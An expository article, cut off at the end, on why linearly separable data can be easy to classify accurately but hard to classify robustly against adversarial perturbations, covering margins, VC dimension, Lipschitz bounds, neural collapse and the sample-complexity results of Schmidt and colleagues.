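# Why linearly separable data can be easy to classify and still hard to classify robustly

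## Standard error, robust error and what it means to learn

A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label, such as "three" or "seven" for a handwritten digit. In machine learning, classifiers are built from labelled examples and usually judged by how often they mislabel inputs not used in training. Researchers have known since 2013 that a classifier can do well on this test and still be easy to fool. An adversary who knows the classifier can change the label it gives an input by shifting the input too slightly for a person to notice. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples, and a classifier that keeps the right label under every small shift is called robust.

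A classifier can be accurate without being robust even in the simplest case, linearly separable data, where one flat boundary divides the two classes without a mistake. A learner needs only a few examples and a tiny model to label new inputs accurately. Labelling them robustly can take far more examples or a much larger model, and linear separability alone does not determine whether it will.

### Two errors

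In binary classification, each input x is a list of d numbers and has a label y, either +1 or −1. For example, the task might be to tell threes (+1) from sevens (−1) in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each MNIST image measures 28 × 28 pixels, so x is a list of d = 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. The theory assumes a fixed probability distribution over pairs (x, y) that the learner does not know. The learner receives a training set of m independent draws from this distribution and picks a classifier f. Test data are further draws that the learner did not use, so the error on them estimates the error on new inputs.

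A halfspace, or linear classifier, multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total: f(x) = sign(w·x + b). The inputs whose total is zero form a hyperplane (a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3), and an input's label depends on which side it lies on.

Limiting how far an adversary may move an image requires a measure of distance. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 is a change with ℓ∞ norm 0.1 but ℓ2 norm 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in either norm. An ℓ∞ adversary with a limit of 0.1 can therefore change every pixel slightly but cannot turn a black pixel white, whereas an ℓ2 adversary with a limit of 1 can do that to one pixel or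 make smaller changes to many.

Write r for the perturbation radius, the largest distance the adversary may move an input in the chosen norm. For a new draw (x, y),

standard error of f = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error of f = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ]

The adversary sees both the input and the classifier before choosing x′, and the correct label is still that of the original image. The adversary can leave the input unchanged (x′ = x), so robust error is never below standard error, and the two are equal at r = 0.

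For a halfspace, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is easy to find. It moves every pixel by r in the direction that lowers the score. The lecture notes *Adversarially Robust Generalization*, by Mądry, Lala and colleagues (2018), show that the total drop is r times the sum of the absolute weights. If all 784 weights are +1 or −1 and r = 0.1, the adversary can shift the score by 78.4. Noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random typically shifts it by about 2.8, because most of the changes cancel. If a halfspace puts most images 20 units on the right side of zero, the noise will rarely change its classifications, but the adversary will almost always succeed. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) reports that, in practice, it is easy to train classifiers to withstand small random perturbations but not small adversarial ones.

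### Two gaps

People use "the robustness gap" for two quantities. The first is robust error minus standard error, both measured on the same new inputs. The second, also called the robust generalization gap, is robust error on new inputs minus robust error on the training set.

A classifier with low standard error can have a robust error of 100%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, against an ℓ∞ adversary with r = 8/255 (eight steps on a 256-step colour scale). Its ordinarily trained reference model has a standard error of 5.2% and a robust error of 100%. The top entry has a standard error of 6.3% and a robust error of 26.3%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives means for 98 robust models that correspond to 12.5% standard error and 46.6% robust error. These robust errors are lower bounds, because evaluators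 count only the perturbations that their attacks find. One leaderboard entry's robust error rose from 24.72% to 26.90% when evaluators tried a different attack.

To see the robust generalization gap one has to know how the robust models came about. The main method is adversarial training, which replaces each training example with the worst perturbation of it that the trainer can find. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, write it as a minimum over a maximum:

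minimize over θ: the average over i of max { loss(f(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r }

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the loss is a smooth penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. The inner maximum represents the adversary. Training usually approximates it by repeatedly changing the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moving the image back within distance r of the original whenever it goes farther. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Theorists often replace this procedure with an idealized learner, the robust empirical risk minimizer, which picks the classifier in its family with the fewest robust errors on the training set, though real training is not guaranteed to match it.

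In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to produce a network that fitted the training set almost perfectly, even against the adversary. On new images its robust accuracy was 47%, a robust generalization gap of about 50 points. Its standard error on new images was only about 13%, some 40 points below its robust error. On MNIST the method reached about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images. Longer training can increase robust error on test images. In a 200-epoch run by Wei and colleagues on CIFAR-10 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), this error was lowest at epoch 108 and then rose, while robust error on the training images kept falling. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still calls robust generalization "a persistent challenge".

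The two gaps need not move together. If an adversary can fool an ordinarily trained network on every test image, it can almost certainly fool the network on every training image too. The robust generalization gap is then about zero, even though the network has no robustness.

### What a halfspace costs to learn

Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a learner needs to reach a given error. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) formally defines it as the smallest m for which some learning algorithm, given m examples, gets its error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same algorithm must do this for every distribution of inputs and whichever classifier in the family supplies the true labels. The δ allows for an unlucky training set.

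The number of examples this takes depends on the capacity of the family, meaning how rich a set of classifiers the learner chooses from. One measure of capacity is the number of parameters. Another is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. The two measures can differ greatly. The rule "answer +1 when sin(θx) is positive" has a single parameter, θ, but its VC dimension is infinite, because for any number of suitably placed points, each possible labelling can be produced by some choice of θ. For common neural networks, the VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

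Halfspaces in the plane have VC dimension 3, which one can show by hand. Suppose the points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) have any labels s₀, s₁ and s₂, each +1 or −1. With b = s₀, w₁ = s₁ − s₀ and w₂ = s₂ − s₀, the score w·x + b equals the label at each point, so all eight labellings are possible. No set of four points allows all sixteen labellings. Either one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, or the four form a quadrilateral with crossing diagonals. In the first case, no line can separate that point from the other three. In the second, no line can separate the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other, because the crossing point would have to lie on both sides.

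The same construction works in d dimensions with d + 1 points, the origin and the d unit vectors. Johann Radon proved in 1921 that any d + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the regions they span) overlap. No hyperplane can separate two such groups, so the VC dimension is d + 1, which is also the number of parameters.

The link from d + 1 to the number of examples comes from a short argument by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which Bousquet and colleagues restate. The learner chooses the maximum-margin halfspace, whose hyperplane is as far as possible from the nearest training point. At most d + 1 training points fix its position, and deleting any of the others leaves it unchanged. We draw m + 1 examples, hide one at random and train on the other m. If the hidden example is not one of the points that fix the halfspace for all m + 1 examples, the learner finds that same halfspace,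 which labels the hidden example correctly. The hidden example is equivalent to a new input, so the chance of a mistake on a new input is at most (d + 1)/(m + 1).

About (d + 1)/ε examples are therefore enough for an expected standard error of ε. For images of 784 pixels and an error of 1%, that is about 78,500 examples. The bound holds for any linearly separable distribution, however close the points lie to the hyperplane, and no algorithm can improve on the order of d/ε in the worst case. Bousquet and colleagues also proved the matching high-probability bound, of order d/ε + (1/ε) log(1/δ), which settled a question open since 1974.

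A low VC dimension gives no such guarantee for robust error. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows why with a family that has one classifier for every subset of m points, whose perturbation balls do not overlap. All the classifiers label the m points +1. Each also labels −1 one spot inside the ball of every point in its subset, and no other classifier uses that spot. The VC dimension is at most 1 because the classifiers hardly ever disagree, but their robust mistakes on the m points form every possible pattern. Combining infinitely many such families gives one from which no learner can reliably pick a robust classifier with any fixed number of examples, even when the family contains a perfectly robust one. A learner that may return a classifier from outside the family can succeed, though it sometimes needs a number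 of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

This problem does not arise for halfspaces. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) showed that the VC dimension of the robust mistakes halfspaces can make is still d + 1 for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. So the adversary does not raise the standard worst-case bound on the number of examples needed to find a halfspace nearly as robust as the best one.

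### The tempting argument

Put together, these facts suggest that robustness on linearly separable data should be cheap:

1. The data is linearly separable.
2. Halfspaces are therefore learnable from few examples.
3. The two classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.
4. So a small model and a modest sample give low robust error.

The first three statements can all be true while the fourth is false, because the robust classifier that exists need not be a halfspace. If points with different labels are always more than 2r apart, then labelling each input by the nearer class gives zero robust error. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) states this for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The boundary of that rule follows the shape of the classes, so it can be curved. In one example, widely spaced points form a long row in the plane, alternately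 slightly above a horizontal line (label +1) and slightly below it (label −1). The line labels every point correctly, but a tiny vertical shift can move any of them across it. A robust boundary has to weave up and down between the points, and no straight line classifies much more than half of them both correctly and robustly. The result of Cullina and colleagues doesn't help here, because even the best halfspace has high robust error. Li and colleagues prove that in high dimensions, a neural network may have to be exponentially large to represent such a boundary.

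That is hardness of one particular kind, and there are others. Nakkiran sets out three hypotheses for why current methods fail to produce robust classifiers, assuming that robust classifiers exist at all (people seem to label images robustly, so for images the assumption is reasonable):

- Data: learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an accurate one.
- Computation: learning a robust classifier takes more computing time.
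- Capacity: the robust classifier itself has to be more complex.

Unlike the data and computation hypotheses, which are about learning, the capacity hypothesis is about the task alone, and would hold even for someone with unlimited examples and training time. Nakkiran illustrates it with an input in which one coordinate carries the label faintly, at strength r. The other coordinates are a bit string z, from which one can compute the label only by evaluating a very hard function. A classifier can be accurate by reading only the faint coordinate, but an adversary with radius r can erase it, so a robust classifier has to evaluate the hard function.

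More than one of the hypotheses can be true of the same problem, and measurements do not always distinguish between them. A large robust generalization gap can occur because the training set is too small to single out a robust classifier that the model could represent. It can also occur when the model is large enough to fit every training image robustly but too small to be robust on new ones. More examples would fix the first problem, but they would not make an undersized model robust.

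## Linear separability, margin and distance between classes

The tempting argument breaks down because two classes can be far apart and still leave almost no room for a hyperplane between them. Write A for the set of all inputs that can occur with the label +1, and B for the set of all inputs that can occur with the label −1. Three properties of these sets matter:

- The data is linearly separable if some halfspace labels every point of A and B correctly, meaning that some w and b make y(w·x + b) positive for every input x with label y.
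- The data is linearly r-separable if some halfspace also gives the correct label to everything within distance r of those points, so that its robust error is 0.
- The class distance is the smallest distance between a point of A and a point of B.

Linear separability does not depend on how one measures distance. The other two properties do, so they need a stated norm.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) defines both linear notions in this way. The word "separated" is ambiguous in this literature. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses "r-separated" to mean that the distance between classes is at least 2r, whether or not a hyperplane separates them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sometimes use the same word for linearly r-separable data.

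### Which property implies which

Linearly r-separable data is linearly separable, because the adversary can leave an input unchanged. Its class distance is also at least 2r. If a point of A and a point of B were 2r or less apart, their midpoint would be within r of both, and a robust classifier would have to give it both labels. The same argument applies to nonlinear classifiers, so no classifier can be robust when points with different labels are that close.

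Linear separability and a large class distance do not imply each other. If the points (0.5, 0.501) and (0.5, 0.499) have different labels, they are linearly separable but only 0.002 apart. If opposite corners of a unit square share a label and adjacent corners do not, the class distance is 1, but no line separates the classes. Even data with both properties can fail to be linearly r-separable, as an example with five points will show.

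For a finite set of points, linear separability guarantees linear r-separability for some positive r, because the nearest point lies at a positive distance from the separating hyperplane and any smaller r works. But that distance can be tiny compared with the adversary's radius. With infinitely many points, there may be no positive r that works. If A contains all positive numbers and B all negative ones, a threshold at zero classifies every point correctly, yet the class distance is zero and no classifier is robust at any positive radius.

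### When a halfspace is robust

For a halfspace, one can work out exactly what the adversary can achieve. Moving x by δ changes the score to

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ)

The adversary controls only the last term and wants it as low as possible. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is the largest value that w·δ can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. With a budget of r the adversary can therefore lower the score by r‖w‖∗ and no more. The halfspace labels x and all its perturbations correctly when

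y(w·x + b) > r‖w‖∗

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, because an adversary who can move the input a fixed ℓ2 distance does best by moving it straight along w. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, which is the formula of Mądry and colleagues from the previous section. The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the ℓ∞ norm, so an adversary with a limit on the sum of all absolute pixel changes does best by changing only the pixel with the largest absolute weight.

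Dividing the score y(w·x + b) by the dual norm ‖w‖∗ gives the distance from a correctly labelled x to the hyperplane, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that brings x to it. The margin of the halfspace is the smallest value of y(w·x + b)/‖w‖∗ over all the points. A halfspace is robust on a finite set of points exactly when its margin exceeds r, and the set is linearly r-separable exactly when some halfspace's margin exceeds r.

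Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes neither the labels nor the margin, so we can scale them to give the nearest point a score of exactly 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖∗. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses this to restate a known result from robust optimization. On linearly separable data, three problems are equivalent: finding the halfspace that withstands the largest perturbations, finding the one with the largest margin, and finding the w of smallest dual norm that gives every point a score of at least 1. So the maximum-margin learner from the previous section, which measures its margin in the ℓ2 norm, already returns the halfspace most robust to ℓ2 perturbations of the training points.

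Checking the robustness of a halfspace takes one line of arithmetic, but the halfspace may still not be robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on classifiers with guaranteed robustness, points out that when a linear classifier has small margins, its robustness guarantees are exact but too small to be useful.

### The same halfspace in two norms

The size of a margin depends heavily on the norm. Take two inputs x = y(0.1, ..., 0.1) in 100 dimensions, one for each label y = ±1. A linear classifier with w = (1, ..., 1) and b = 0 gives both inputs the score y(w·x) = 100 × 0.1 = 10. The ℓ2 norm of w is √100 = 10, so the ℓ2 margin is 10/10 = 1. The ℓ1 norm of w is 100, so the ℓ∞ margin is only 10/100 = 0.1. Moving every coordinate by 0.1 toward 0 reduces both scores to 0. This change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.

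The ℓ∞ margin of a halfspace is at most its ℓ2 margin and at least 1/√d of it, because the ℓ1 norm of w is at least its ℓ2 norm and at most √d times as large. No example can therefore show a discrepancy larger than a factor of √d, which is 28 for images of 784 pixels.

The halfspace w = (1, 0, ..., 0) uses only the first coordinate. Its score on both inputs is 0.1, and both norms of w equal 1, so its margin is 0.1 in either norm. An ℓ∞ adversary needs a perturbation of the same size to fool it as to fool the halfspace that uses all 100 coordinates, but an ℓ2 adversary needs one only a tenth as large. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, both halfspaces have a standard error of 0, but the robust error is 1 for the halfspace that uses one coordinate and 0 for the halfspace that uses all 100. Linear r-separability guarantees that a robust halfspace exists, but not that every accurate halfspace is robust.

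The halfspace with the largest margin in one norm may not have the largest margin in another. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) gives an example with two points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, and halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The largest ℓ∞ margin is 0.5, achieved by w = (1, 0). The largest ℓ2 margin is about 0.56, achieved by w = (2, 1), but the ℓ∞ margin of that halfspace is only 1.25/3, or about 0.42. An ℓ∞ adversary with a radius of 0.45 can therefore make w = (2, 1) misclassify the first point, while w = (1, 0) still classifies both correctly.

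Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a robust halfspace as one that separates the classes even when every point is replaced by a ball of radius r centered on it. In the plane, these balls are discs for the ℓ2 norm and squares for the ℓ∞ norm. A line that just misses the discs may cut through a corner of a square.

### A robust classifier made of distances

One can write the previous section's rule, which labels each input by the nearer class, as a formula. Let d(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest point of A, and d(x, B) the distance to the nearest point of B. Li and colleagues define

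f(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A)) / (d(x, A) + d(x, B))

and label x by the sign of f(x). The value is 1 on A, −1 on B and 0 wherever the two classes are equally near.

Suppose the class distance is D, with D > 2r, and the adversary moves a point x of A by at most r, to x′. Then x′ is within r of A, since x belongs to A. Every point of B is at least D from x and therefore at least D − r from x′, which is more than r. Thus x′ is nearer to A than to B, and f(x′) is positive. The same argument works for points of B. It uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds in any norm. Yang and colleagues had earlier proved a version for any number of classes, in which the classifier picks the nearest class.

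Together with the midpoint argument, this shows that a robust classifier exists if the classes are more than 2r apart and cannot exist if they are less than 2r apart. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in standard image datasets are more than 2r apart at the usual radii, except for a few duplicate or very noisy images. They concluded that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict, and attributed the apparent conflict to current training methods. Li and colleagues accept the existence proof but object that it does not address network size.

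The objection is a serious one, because the formula for f contains all of A and B. For a finite data set, a network of modest size is enough. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) describes networks whose units compute ℓ∞ distances instead of weighted sums, and proves that two layers, with a number of hidden units proportional to the number n of data points, can label a well-separated data set with perfect robustness. Such a network can act as a nearest-neighbour classifier, so it in effect stores the data. But a classifier with low robust error on new images has to handle every image that might turn up, and there can be astronomically more than n of them.

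The proof also doesn't show how to learn the classifier from data. A learner sees only a sample from A and B, so it cannot compute the distance to points outside that sample. Yang and colleagues note that their classifier resembles the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. The two coincide only in the limit of infinitely many examples, or if the learner is told what A and B are.

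### Five points that no line can classify robustly

The alternating row from the previous section, which comes from a construction by Li and colleagues, needs only five points to show how far apart class distance and margin can be. The points are equally likely, and the adversary can move each by up to 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Point | x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.501 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.499 | −1 |
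| 3 | 0.6 | 0.501 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.499 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.501 | +1 |

Neighbouring points differ by 0.2 in x₁ and by 0.002 in x₂, so the class distance is 0.2. A robust classifier requires only a class distance above 0.1, so one exists for this data.

The horizontal line x₂ = 1/2 labels all five points correctly, so its standard error is 0. But every point lies only 0.001 from the line, and the adversary can move each point 50 times that far, so the line's robust error is 1. Any other line that labels all five points correctly passes within 0.003 of each of them, so the adversary can still push every point across it.

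A line can be robust on at most three of the five points, so every line has a robust error of at least 2/5. The adversary can move any point straight up or down onto the line x₂ = 1/2, so a halfspace that is robust at point i must give the correct label to (i/5, 1/2). Along x₂ = 1/2, the score of a halfspace is a linear function of x₁, so its label changes at most once from left to right. The correct labels are +, −, +, −, +, and a halfspace can match at most three of them, for example by answering + at the first point and − at all the others.

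The vertical line x₁ = 0.3 reaches this bound, as does the classifier that always answers +1, but the line's standard error is also 2/5. In a longer row of K alternating points, a line can be robustly correct on at most K/2 + 1 of them.

A classifier that switches its label between neighbouring points can have zero robust error. For example, it can output + for x₁ below 0.3, − between 0.3 and 0.5, + between 0.5 and 0.7, − between 0.7 and 0.9, and + beyond. Each point is then 0.1 away from the nearest switch, twice as far as the adversary can move it. The accurate horizontal line relies only on x₂, which the adversary can overwrite completely, whereas this classifier ignores x₂. Position along the row still identifies each point after any perturbation, but a halfspace cannot use it to separate the classes because the labels alternate.

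The robust rule has to switch between classes four times, while the linear rule needs only one boundary. In the plane, the number of switches grows in proportion to the number of points, which is manageable. In high dimensions, however, the row of points becomes a grid, and the number of points in it grows exponentially with the dimension.

The margin is much smaller than the class distance here because a separating hyperplane must also separate the convex hulls of the two classes. If all the points of A lie on one side of a hyperplane at a distance of at least m, then so do all their weighted averages, which make up the convex hull of A. Ho-Nguyen, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online Large-Margin Classification via Dual Certificates*, prove that the largest margin any halfspace can have is half the distance between the two convex hulls. Their proof covers the ℓ2 norm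 and others with smoothly rounded balls. It does not cover ℓ∞, but ℓ2 and ℓ∞ give the same answer for these five points. The hull of the positive points is the segment from (0.2, 0.501) to (1.0, 0.501). It passes 0.002 above point 2, although the nearest positive point is 0.2 away, so the largest margin is 0.001. Making the offset smaller than 0.001 would shrink the margin further and leave the class distance at 0.2, so even a large class distance gives no lower bound on the margin.

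The same five points show why a large class distance does not make a robust classifier learnable. Suppose a learner has seen points 1 to 4 and uses the nearest-neighbour rule. Point 4 is the closest example to point 5, so the learner labels point 5 as −1, which is wrong even without an adversary. The class distance only limits how close points with different labels can be, so a new point can still be far from the examples that share its label.

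### Separability inside a network

The hyperplanes discussed so far separate data in input space. A neural network that classifies images usually also ends in a linear layer, but this layer acts on a list of features φ(x) that the earlier layers compute from the image. Training tends to make the data linearly separable in feature space, even when no hyperplane separates it in pixel space. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that when training continues long after the training error reaches zero, the last-layer features of each class contract towards a single point, and these points end up as far apart as possible. They named this neural collapse.

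The adversary perturbs the image, however, and what this does to the features depends on how strongly φ stretches distances. A map φ has Lipschitz constant L if

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

with L the smallest number for which this holds. If the features of x lie at a distance m from the final hyperplane, an adversary has to move them by at least m, which requires moving x by at least m/L. So a margin of m in feature space guarantees a radius of m/L in input space, and nothing more.

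The five points show how much can depend on L. Each feature map below sends the positive points to +1 and the negative points to −1, so a threshold at zero separates the classes with a margin of 1.

| Feature map | L in the ℓ∞ norm | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1000(x₂ − 1/2) | 1000 | 0.001 |
| −cos(5πx₁) | 15.7 | 0.064 |
| the distance ratio f(x) | 10 | 0.1 |

The features of the five points do not distinguish these maps. Yet the first map is equivalent to the fragile horizontal line, while the other two withstand the adversary's perturbations of up to 0.05. The guaranteed radius can also be smaller than the true one. The cosine map changes sign only at a distance of 0.1 from each point, although m/L is just 0.064. The guarantee is tight for the distance ratio. Li and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is at most 2 divided by the class distance, so the guaranteed radius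 is half the class distance, the largest any classifier can achieve.

A large margin alone is thus no evidence of robustness. Multiplying all the features by 100 multiplies the margin by 100, but it also multiplies the Lipschitz constant L by 100. Brau and colleagues show the effect on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, a ResNet-56, scored the correct class 10.2 higher than the runner-up, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to close this margin. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 for the same image, more than three times the size of that perturbation. With several classes, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is the margin between the top two scores divided by √2·L, so the second network's margin was only about 0.34, some thirty times smaller than the ResNet's.

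For a trained network, L is usually unknown. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but Brau and colleagues warn that this bound is typically far too pessimistic. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the bound is 1,024, even if no single perturbation is doubled by every layer. The standard attention layers in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so m/L provides no robustness guarantee for them.

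A similar problem arises for kernel classifiers, which are halfspaces in a feature space chosen in advance. A perturbation ball around an input can have an awkward shape in that space. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn a robust halfspace, and they cite this awkward shape as the main difficulty in extending the bound to kernel classifiers.

Neural collapse is a practical test of this distinction because it separates classes in feature space about as cleanly as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that it was associated with better robustness to adversarial examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined this claim in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two standard image networks on CIFAR-10 until the features had collapsed, then perturbed the training images. Random noise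 with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed the clusters, but adversarial perturbations with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 made the features "leap" from the correct cluster to the neighbourhood of another one. When the attacker chose the wrong class in advance, the attack succeeded on every image.

Su and colleagues also studied networks that resist such attacks. After adversarial training, the features collapsed again, and the perturbed training images now fell in the same clusters as the originals. TRADES, a variant that penalizes a network for changing its prediction when the image is perturbed, also produced robust networks, but their features did not collapse. Feature collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

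## Two simple data models in which robustness needs more examples

In the row of five points, no halfspace was robust, so extra examples could not have helped a linear learner. But even when a robust halfspace exists, a learner can fail to find it because it has too few training examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* presents two data models simple enough to analyze this failure by hand. In both, a single training example is enough for a standard classification error of 1%. Robustness requires many more examples for every learner in the Gaussian model, but only for linear learners in the Bernoulli model.

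### The Gaussian model

Take a list θ of d numbers whose ℓ2 norm is √d, so that a typical entry has size 1. To generate an example, toss a fair coin for the label y and set

x = yθ + noise

where each coordinate receives its own Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ. The inputs labelled +1 form a round cloud centred at θ, and the inputs labelled −1 form an identical cloud centred at −θ. The learner does not know θ.

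The noise level σ is a constant times d^(1/4). A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3072 and d^(1/4) is about 7.4. If σ = 4.8, the noise in each coordinate is almost five times as large as the signal. A classifier that uses only one coordinate is then wrong 42% of the time, but one that combines all 3072 with the right weights is almost never wrong.

For an ℓ∞ adversary with radius r, Schmidt and colleagues proved the following:

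- One example is enough to find a halfspace with a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability.
- About r²√d examples are enough to find a halfspace with a robust error of at most 1%, for r up to 1/4. (If r is below d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough.)
- With fewer than about r²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm of any kind does noticeably better than guessing. Its robust error, averaged over the possible θ, is at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

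Here "about" means up to constant factors that do not depend on d. Cullina and colleagues give a worst-case bound for halfspaces that is of order d with or without an adversary. The results here are compatible with that bound because the Gaussian model is far easier than the worst case, and the adversary removes only part of that advantage.

### Where the √d comes from

The learner in the positive results multiplies each training input by its label, which turns it into θ plus noise, and then averages. With m examples, the noise in each coordinate of the average shrinks by a factor of √m:

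w = θ + noise of size σ/√m per coordinate

The learner uses w as the weights of a halfspace with b = 0. On a new example, the score y(w·x) has a mean of about θ·θ = d. The noise in that example gives the score a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is about √d × √(1 + σ²/m). With one training example and a large σ, this standard deviation is about σ²√d. If σ is a constant c times d^(1/4), it is about c²d, which is the same fraction of the mean in every dimension. So d^(1/4) is the fastest σ can grow with d while a single training example still gives an accurate classifier.

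An ℓ∞ adversary lowers the score by r‖w‖₁. When m is small, most of each weight in w is noise, and the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√m. The adversary therefore gains about

r × d × 0.8σ/√m

For the score to stay positive, this must be less than d, so

m > 0.64 r²σ²

Substituting σ² = c²√d gives a number of examples proportional to r²√d.

The noise in the weights has a limited effect on accuracy because its contributions on a new input have random signs and mostly cancel. But the adversary chooses the sign of every change to the input, so every noisy weight adds to the adversary's gain. Once m is well above σ², the noise in w no longer dominates. The ℓ1 norm of w is then close to that of θ, which is at most d, and an adversary with r below 1 can no longer cancel the signal.

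With d = 3072, σ = 4.8 and every entry of θ equal to +1 or −1, the formulas give these errors for a typical training set:

| Training examples | Standard error | Robust error, r = 1/4 | Robust error, r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 48% | 99% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 14 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 0.8% |

After one example, the halfspace is accurate, but at r = 1/2 its robust error is much higher than the 50% of a classifier that always answers +1.

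The expression r²√d equals 3.5 at r = 1/4 and 13.9 at r = 1/2, close to the 5 and 14 examples the learner needs for a robust error below 1%. The match is partly luck, because the expression omits constants. Schmidt and colleagues prove a guarantee with a constant factor of 64, which gives 222 examples at r = 1/4. Their guarantee also requires σ to be at most d^(1/4)/32, or about 0.23.

Fourteen examples is not many in absolute terms. √3072 is only about 55, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The model shows how the number of examples needed for robustness can grow with the dimension, but it does not predict how many photographs a network needs.

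### Why no algorithm does better

To cover every learning algorithm, not just averaging, Schmidt and colleagues draw each entry of θ at random from a standard Gaussian and work out what anyone could know about θ after seeing m examples. By Bayes' rule, the best guess is the average w shrunk to u = w × m/(m + σ²). As far as the learner can tell, new inputs labelled +1 come from a Gaussian cloud centred at u, and those labelled −1 from an identical cloud centred at −u.

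Suppose that no entry of u is larger than r in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract u from every input labelled +1 and add u to every input labelled −1, which centres both clouds at zero. The learner has no information that distinguishes them, so whatever classifier it chose is wrong half the time on average.

The entries of u have a typical size of √m/σ when m is small compared with σ². The largest of d such entries is about √(2 log d) times the typical size. The adversary therefore succeeds as long as

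m ≤ r²σ² / (2 log d)

which is again r²√d up to constants, divided by log d. The logarithm appears because the adversary has to be able to cancel even the largest entry.

This adversary is weaker than the definition of robust error allows. It applies one fixed shift to each class, and it can compute these shifts from the training set without seeing the classifier. The same shifts defeat any classifier trained on those examples. In practice, adversarial examples made for one network also often fool another.

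*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) restates the lower bound with an explicit constant. For σ² = √d, the bound rules out robust learning from r²√d/(8 log d) or fewer examples. At d = 3072, this number is about 0.2 even for r = 1/2, so the theorem does not rule out robust learning from a single example. For r = 1/2, it does so only once d reaches about 145,000.

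The bound also depends on how much the learner knows in advance. A learner that already knew θ would need no examples, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building more prior knowledge into a network could reduce the number it needs. They add that real images may contain less noise than the model does. Less noise would greatly lower the requirement, which is r²σ² and depends on the dimension only because the model lets σ grow like d^(1/4).

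### The Bernoulli model

In the Gaussian model, the best robust classifier is a halfspace, so a richer family of classifiers offers no advantage. In the Bernoulli model, a richer family does help. Every coordinate of an input x is +1 or −1, much like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST, and so is every entry of θ. Each coordinate of x independently equals the corresponding entry of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ. The bias τ is a constant times d^(−1/4), so a classifier needs many coordinates to predict the label reliably.

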